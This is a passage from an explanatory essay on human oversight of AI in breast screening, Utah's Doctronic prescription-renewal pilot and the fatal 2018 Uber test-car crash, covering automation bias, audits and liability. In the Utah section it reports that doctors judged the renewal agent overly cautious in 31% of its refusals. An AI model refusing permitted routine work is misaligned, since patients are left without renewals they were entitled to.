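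A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used real software and its real mistakes. Ten readers from England's public screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with it, while a camera tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without AI, but fell to 39% with the software, which did not mark where they were. The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second with the software than without it.

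The readers did better with AI on the 14 mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% with it and 21% without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that their scepticism towards the software's marks was reasonably well judged. Another possible explanation is that low suspicion scores reassured them, in which case they were deferring to the software here as well and happened to benefit. The software displayed anything scoring 10 or more out of 100, so many marks may have had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read without AI, and only two did with it.

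Experience may protect people more from an agent's false alarms than from its missed findings, because only a false alarm gives an expert something specific to examine and reject. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small experiment on brain scans, false findings by an AI reduced the share of readings that inexperienced readers called normal from 63% to 23%. They did not affect the most experienced readers.

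Human colleagues can mislead a radiologist too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed a human first reader with those who followed an AI. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Pairs with an AI first reader were still less accurate overall (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Part of automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to agree with the first reader, whether human or AI.

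Explanations may help more here than they did in hospital triage. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists showed automation bias in 36% of the altered cases. When the software added a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation, the figure fell to about 17%. Presenting the explanation as a picture may have helped, as in the firefighting experiment. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps on their third reading of the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

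These findings are compatible with MASAI, because a team can find more cancers overall even when automation bias makes radiologists miss some they would have found alone. In a partly invented example, the software marks 85 of 100 cancers. A radiologist working alone finds 75% of those 85 and 71% of the other 15, or about 74 in total. With the software she finds 90% of the 85 but only 39% of the 15, as in the English experiment, or about 82 in total. About 13 women gain an early diagnosis, but about five lose one because the radiologist would have seen their cancers without the software.

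### Who answers for a missed cancer

Each of those five women would have a hard time finding out that she was one of them. If one did, her complaint would usually begin with the radiologist, a licensed professional who owes a duty to each patient individually. The fact that the programme found more cancers overall does not answer her complaint.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that, in both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Whether the doctor breached the duty depends on the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by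 each side. In Germany, the court appoints its own expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

Missing a cancer is not in itself negligent. Pairs of Swedish radiologists gave the all-clear to 93 women who turned out to have cancer within about two years, and nobody would call all of those readings negligent. Juries find it difficult to distinguish a miss from negligence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even lay people can see it, and they wonder why a trained specialist didn't. If an AI agent marked the right spot at the time, the radiologist is in a worse position, because the case file then contains proof that the cancer was detectable.

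The hospital may also have to pay. It is often liable for its employees' negligence, and it can be negligent itself, for instance by buying unsuitable software or failing to train anyone to use it. The rules vary widely between countries. Sweden's patient insurance compensates people for avoidable injuries, including late diagnoses, without requiring proof of negligence, so a woman in MASAI would have had much less reason to sue her radiologist than a woman in Chicago.

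Claims against the manufacturer are harder. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the law in the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly classes software as a product. For software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, patients will be able to claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. They will still need to prove the defect, and software that misses some cancers may not be defective if its manufacturer said it would miss some. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that the cause of an error is difficult to establish when nobody can see how the system reached its output.

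In MASAI's arrangement, this leaves the radiologist more exposed than her practical control justifies. She decides what to do about the image in front of her, but she didn't choose the cut-off that removed the second reader, and she can't check whether a software update changed what a score of 9 means. An editorial on the English experiment, quoted by Hall, recommends that each institution regularly test its software on images from its own population, which only the hospital or the programme can do.

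### What mock jurors think of disagreeing with the machine

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a public verdict, so researchers have turned to hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 56% when the description didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

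The radiologist made the same mistake and did the same harm each time, so the difference comes entirely from the software's output. This difference may be rational, because a warning is evidence, and a doctor who dismisses one may deserve more blame than a doctor who never had it. How much more depends on how often the software gives false warnings, and people who don't know this tend to assume that the software is rarely wrong. Participants were more lenient when they were told the error rates. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

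The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a similar bleed that an AI had flagged. If the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. If the radiologist had first formed an opinion without the AI and then read the scan again with it, 52.9% did, even though the error was the same.

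Participants in both experiments read written summaries, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury. Evidence from other settings shows a smaller effect in the same direction. Tacconelli and colleagues asked American and German lay people, and 248 German physicians, about an invented cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended a dose, and the patient's doctor had either accepted or rejected it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. The German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts, gave rejecting it an average rating of 5.3 out of 7 and accepting it 6.0. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it were rated about equally reasonable. Even doctors who rejected standard advice were rated well above the middle of the scale,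 so these results fall well short of showing that they would lose in court.

For a radiologist who knows about these attitudes, agreeing with a flag is legally the safest response. An unnecessary recall seldom leads to a lawsuit, but missing a cancer that the software had marked may well lead to one. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He points out that unnecessary recalls put patients through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

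In MASAI, radiologists declined to recall about 400 of the 655 women in the top 1% of risk. Had they recalled all of them as a precaution, recalls in the AI group would have risen by more than a third, from 1,110 to about 1,510. Only 82 women in the entire group had a cancer that surfaced before the next screening, so at least 318 of the 400 would have had further tests despite having no such cancer.

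The incentive is weakest where a patient most needs an independent opinion. If the AI gives a mammogram a score of 2 and the radiologist also sees nothing, the jury experiments suggest that her legal risk is little higher than if she had worked without AI, and perhaps slightly lower. Yet the English readers did very badly on cancers that the AI missed in this way. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested that making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. That seems right only if they are as accountable for agreeing with the AI as for disagreeing with it.

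Reading each scan first without AI would at least partly address both problems. It would protect the radiologist in court and make her search the whole image before the software could influence her. MASAI did this only partly, since its radiologists looked at the scan before they saw the marks but after they saw the score. Hiding the score as well would lose the "beneficial bias", and a second look at every image would use up some of the time the software saves.

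### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Software for reading mammograms will normally count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before it goes on sale. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

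That covers information, skill and authority, three of the four parts of practical control. Neither article specifies how much time the overseer must have, unless "support" includes it. Awareness of automation bias may also be a weak remedy. A radiologist who knows about it can still search an unmarked image less thoroughly, because she cannot tell which unmarked images contain a cancer.

Article 14 requires a second person in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Nobody may normally act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. Cancer screening has no such rule, and MASAI's arrangement, with one radiologist for most women and a human decision in every case, appears to fit the Act comfortably.

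None of this binds the makers of mammography software yet. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for emergency triage, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

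The Act will do much less for the other two domains. It doesn't apply to AI that companies supply or armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore use software that proposes targets without meeting Article 14's requirements, although the laws of war still apply. Cars fall under the EU's separate vehicle approval system. The Act only tells the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, into account when the Commission writes future rules under that system. Until it does so, Article 14 doesn't protect the driver of a car that steers itself.

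## Renewing prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish screening trial, but Utah is testing whether an agent can make some medical decisions without a doctor. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors are due to approve every renewal at first, then to read renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy, and eventually to check a small sample.

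Doctors were still checking every renewal seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Until then, Utah had tried only an advisory design. The later phases would be pre-instructed, with people exercising control through the list of permitted drugs, the rules for handing a case to a doctor, and the audits.

### A routine renewal and a risky one

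The rules come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed it in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin D and ibuprofen to statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Doctronic's agent may renew one of these for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The agent may not start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance.

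Farah, an invented patient, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. She opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to hers and searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. The agent then asks how and why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in her health, and any tests she should have had. Nothing she says raises a concern, so the agent approves a 90-day supply. In the first phase, a doctor licensed in Utah reads the case before the prescription goes to her pharmacy. In later phases, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy, labelled so that the pharmacist knows an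 AI renewed it.

Gus, another invented patient, takes the blood thinner apixaban. He tells the agent that he bruises easily and has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, which increases his risk of bleeding. The agent must hand him over to a doctor. The agreement requires this whenever a case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing harm. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

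But whether the agent hands Gus over to a doctor depends on what he tells it. If he forgets to mention the ibuprofen, Surescripts won't show it, because he bought it without a prescription. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that the agent ask everyone with a prescription like Gus's about specific signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. These questions would protect Gus even if no doctor ever read his file. The memorandum also proposed a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file.

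A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that the agent can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so Farah could answer all the agent's questions honestly and still need a different dose.

### What the audits can catch

Under the agreement, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company has described a stricter first phase, in which doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication (Fortune, 2026).

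A hypothetical example shows what the agreement's version could detect. Suppose one renewal in 500 is dangerous, each patient has one renewal, and any doctor who read a dangerous one would recognise it. The chance of finding no dangerous renewals is 61% in the first 250 but only 8% in the first 1,250, so the first two phases together would probably expose the problem. If the problem appeared only later, perhaps after a software update, the audits would be much less likely to catch it quickly. With 1,000 renewals a month, two would be dangerous, and a 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time. Catching one would take about five months on average, by which time about ten patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

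Even that assumes the file contains the evidence. If Gus forgets to mention the ibuprofen, a doctor who reads his answers sees the same reassuring file that the agent saw.

The results from the first five months, reported by Fierce Healthcare, have a similar limitation. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it. The second doctor saw only cases the first had doubted, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

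The 91% may be less worrying than it sounds, because reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board. When the agent declined to renew a prescription, doctors thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

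Adjusting the threshold would spare patients like Farah a needless delay, but it could also let through more patients like Gus. Whoever adjusts it affects far more patients than a doctor reading one file, as did whoever chose the cut-off for a second reader in the Swedish trial. Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the agent in every phase, but its agreement with Utah sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase.

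Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and agreement with doctors, along with complaints and a random selection of redacted cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it becomes aware of, but it may not learn of every case. A patient with internal bleeding, for example, would go to an emergency department, where staff might not think to tell Doctronic. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The agreement was due to end after 12 months, in October 2026, but the state could extend it once by up to a year.

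### A waiver, a promise and an insurance policy

A doctor who signs a renewal has a chance to catch a mistake, takes on a duty to the patient, and can lose their licence for neglecting that duty. Because an agent has no licence to lose, Utah uses a substitute for these safeguards, which begins with a waiver. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

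The waiver also protects doctors who work for Doctronic. A renewal may still name a doctor as the prescriber, but the division won't discipline that doctor merely for relying on the agent, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This avoids making the doctor a moral crumple zone. It also means that patients can no longer tell from the name on the prescription who made the decision.

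The pharmacist might take the blame instead. In the final phase, a pharmacist would be the last licensed professional to handle every renewal, and would have the right to refer it to a doctor but no guaranteed access to the patient's answers. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, from the law firm Quarles, lists the pharmacist's legal responsibility for such prescriptions as an unsettled question.

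The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and leaves patients free to sue. Yet the company asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office found this inconsistent with a pilot in which the company takes part in prescribing. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's presentation to the medical board lists clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

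Doctronic says it also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, though the agreement doesn't require any. Insurance makes a harmed patient with a valid claim more likely to be paid, but it is unclear how a court would judge such a claim. Michelle Mello, a health law professor who sits on Utah's advisory group for healthcare AI, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out liability, mostly because nobody has asked them to. A court applying the usual standard of care would have to decide whether to compare the agent with a careful doctor, a hurried one or another agent.

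Utah can't waive federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that directly affects treatment. Doctronic's executives regard their agent as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that they wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and has indicated it will take a hands-off approach. That makes enforcement unlikely for now, but a future administration could take a different view.

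Federal law on prescribing is a separate problem. Law professor Sara Gerke, quoted on a newer Utah pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether an AI tool can prescribe or refill at all, or only licensed human physicians can. Under the Doctronic agreement, the company bears this risk and must obtain any federal permission it needs.

### The argument over routine sign-off

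The best argument for removing the doctor is that patients can't always get one. According to the AI office's memorandum, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal agent could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. But the agent can help patients who struggle to get an appointment. Pavelle told Fortune that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* page says there is currently no renewal fee, whereas a video visit with one of its doctors cost $39 when the company applied to join the pilot.

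Supporters also say that the doctor's signature often involves little review. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests and pays limited attention to each patient's recent tests, though it acknowledges that good national data are scarce. Pharmacists in most states can already issue some emergency refills without reaching the prescriber. In Utah, these can last 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed.

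The office admits that these comparisons are imperfect, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and missing medical records matter most in long-term illness. It argues that the drug list excludes the drugs for which records matter most, so it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, without requiring either. But in the same memorandum, the office gives kidney tests for people on metformin as an example of what records can add, and metformin is on the list. The list therefore reduces the risk from missing records by less than the office suggests.

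The American Medical Association warned that prescription renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed on 20 April. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months.

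The state refused the next day. Officials said in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it was already safe because a doctor checked every renewal. This is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't justify the third, which worried the board because most renewals would reach patients without a doctor's check.

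Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Some workers may well have such fears, but their objections should still be judged on their merits, and the state has accepted at least one. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and a drug of that kind has since come off the list.

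Mello worries that the state will approve one use of AI and soon find that it has allowed many more. Doctronic's agent is not allowed to start a treatment, but in September 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which another company's agent issues first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription. For the next 500, doctors review prescriptions daily, after the agent has issued them. After that, they check only a weekly sample. The drugs are low-risk, and the agent can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Even so, Utah let an agent start treatments, which is a harder decision than renewing them, before the Doctronic pilot had shown much about renewals.

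### Why accuracy doesn't settle who should answer

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the agent's performance better in 36.1% of them.

If agents become more accurate than doctors, a doctor who overrules one may do more harm than good. But these figures don't show that Doctronic's agent is more accurate than doctors at renewing prescriptions. They mostly measure agreement with clinicians, who can be wrong too, and the consultations were for urgent care, whereas the renewals are for long-term conditions.

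Even a very accurate agent would make some mistakes. As in breast screening, good overall results don't determine who owes a harmed patient an explanation or compensation.

The kind of error matters more for that question. A tired doctor's slip usually harms one patient, while a badly written handover rule can harm every patient it applies to until somebody rewrites it. People at Doctronic and in the state's AI office can rewrite the rule, so they should have to explain the harm. Under the agreement, Doctronic must cover claims against the office that arise from Doctronic's work, while the office can change the rules or end the pilot at any time and must report its findings to the legislature.

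## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake, after hours without one, whereas a doctor reviewing a prescription renewal can put the file aside and come back to it. On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, supervising its software, when it failed to respond to Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was crossing the road. The car hit and killed Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

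### Levels of driving automation

The car industry uses a scale from the engineering body SAE International to sort driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, the human is driving. Level 0 has no automation, while a Level 2 system both steers and controls the speed. According to a handout from PAVE (2026), a public education campaign, people using such features must supervise them constantly, even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the system drives, but the human must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, doesn't need a human driver but works only in limited areas or conditions. A Level 5 system would work everywhere.

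The driver's duty to watch the road therefore ends between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns crash avoidance to the system from Level 3 upwards.

Vasquez had the duties of a Level 2 driver, although two sources place Uber's test car at higher levels. Uber required her to watch the road all the time, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to step in without waiting for a request. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the intended level as 4, because Uber was developing the car to drive itself along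 mapped routes. The human-factors expert Marc Green calls it Level 3 in *Death By Uber 1*.

This was a divided design, but unlike the agent in the Dutch triage simulation, Uber's could leave an emergency to Vasquez without alerting her.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second loop of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road under street lights, away from any crosswalk. About six seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data and cameras.

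| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
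| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounds and software plans to slow gradually |
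| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have helped it predict where she was going. When a classification lasted long enough to produce a prediction, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It therefore predicted that she would continue along the next lane, but she was walking across it.

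Even if the software had classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not allow for the possibility that pedestrians away from a crosswalk might cross, and could predict this only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing in the wrong place.

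The second problem was that Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second after recognising an emergency that called for very hard or very sudden braking. This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of the impact.

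The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the maximum permitted rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake would probably have done much better, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming no reaction from the driver. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing the car usually gave her time to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in this result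 and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but the British organisation Thatcham Research also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Who could have prevented the crash

Vasquez had the last chance to prevent the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. Vasquez had the authority to take over, three weeks of training and an unobstructed view, but she looked up too late.

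An operator who saw Herzberg would have needed part of the two to four seconds to judge whether the car was about to brake by itself, and the tablet on the dashboard showed only the route and the car's movement. The police also judged the crash avoidable, but Green objects that they based their analysis on ordinary drivers, although people supervising automation react more slowly. That is a good reason to doubt the exact figures, but it doesn't change the fact that the operator looked down for five seconds.

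Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, saying that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some employees heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denies that cost was a factor. A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for Vasquez to use a phone.

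Managers also knew that operators used their phones. Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. It fired nine and retrained the others. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in every car. He also said that a much smaller fleet would be less likely to have an accident.

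The engineers could have kept the factory brake running. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out the priorities with Volvo. When testing resumed in December 2018, the factory brake stayed on, the software kept an object's history after reclassifying it, and each car had two operators and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

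Uber had only one operator in the car, although it had used two a few months earlier, so it didn't need hindsight to see that it could add a second. Its decision to restart testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop came after the death, when the flaws were easier to fix.

Arizona could have required a safety plan before allowing the tests. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Arizona's governor then publicly invited Uber to Arizona. The state required no application for tests with someone in the car, so no official had to ask how Uber would keep that person attentive.

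### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works. It resembles the automation bias of the radiologists who missed cancers their software hadn't marked, except that a complacent person may not be looking at all. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain, unless something else keeps that person attentive.

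Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, the car prompted her to take over once, and she returned it to autonomous mode 13 seconds later. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing had happened. Each uneventful glance gave her a little more reason to think the next would be safe.

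Other people supervising self-driving cars also got distracted. In 2013 Google let employees commute in self-driving prototypes on condition that they watched the road. Wired reports that they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and that Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to aim for full automation. An Uber operator in Pittsburgh, Adam Caplinger, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light. His managers then showed him a recording in which he kept typing after the car had moved off, which he didn't remember doing.

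These are anecdotes, but they fit the research. Caplinger's case suggests that operators may not know how often they look away, so telling them to concentrate is unlikely to be enough. A chime or a colleague can interrupt a lapse that the operator hasn't noticed.

Complacency only partly explains Vasquez's behaviour. Records from the streaming service Hulu show that her personal phone began playing the talent show *The Voice* at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered public roads. Boredom on that trip can't have been the reason, although after more than 70 uneventful loops she may have thought the risk was small.

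What she was looking at remains in dispute. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she had been reading a messaging program used by Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, though the phone was outside the camera's view. If her lawyers were right, Uber's working practices may have helped to distract her. Either way, she was failing in her duty to watch the road.

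### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. The daughter told Wired that the sum was in the low millions of dollars. The company settled with Herzberg's parents and son months later.

The criminal case took more than five years. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. Polk returned the case to the local office to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would have seen, because she thought the collision video was probably misleading.

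Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which according to ABC15 carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that with only one employee in the car, a crash "was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Since the autumn before the crash, Uber had given her two jobs, watching the road and recording events. The second job counts more against Uber than in favour of Vasquez, because she wasn't recording anything when the car hit Herzberg.

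The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight, as contributing factors. It noted that 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

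Such findings have limited consequences. The NTSB can recommend changes but doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Uber had to explain its actions to investigators, lost permission to test in Arizona and laid off its staff there. A month after Polk's letter, Uber's self-driving division received a $1 billion investment.

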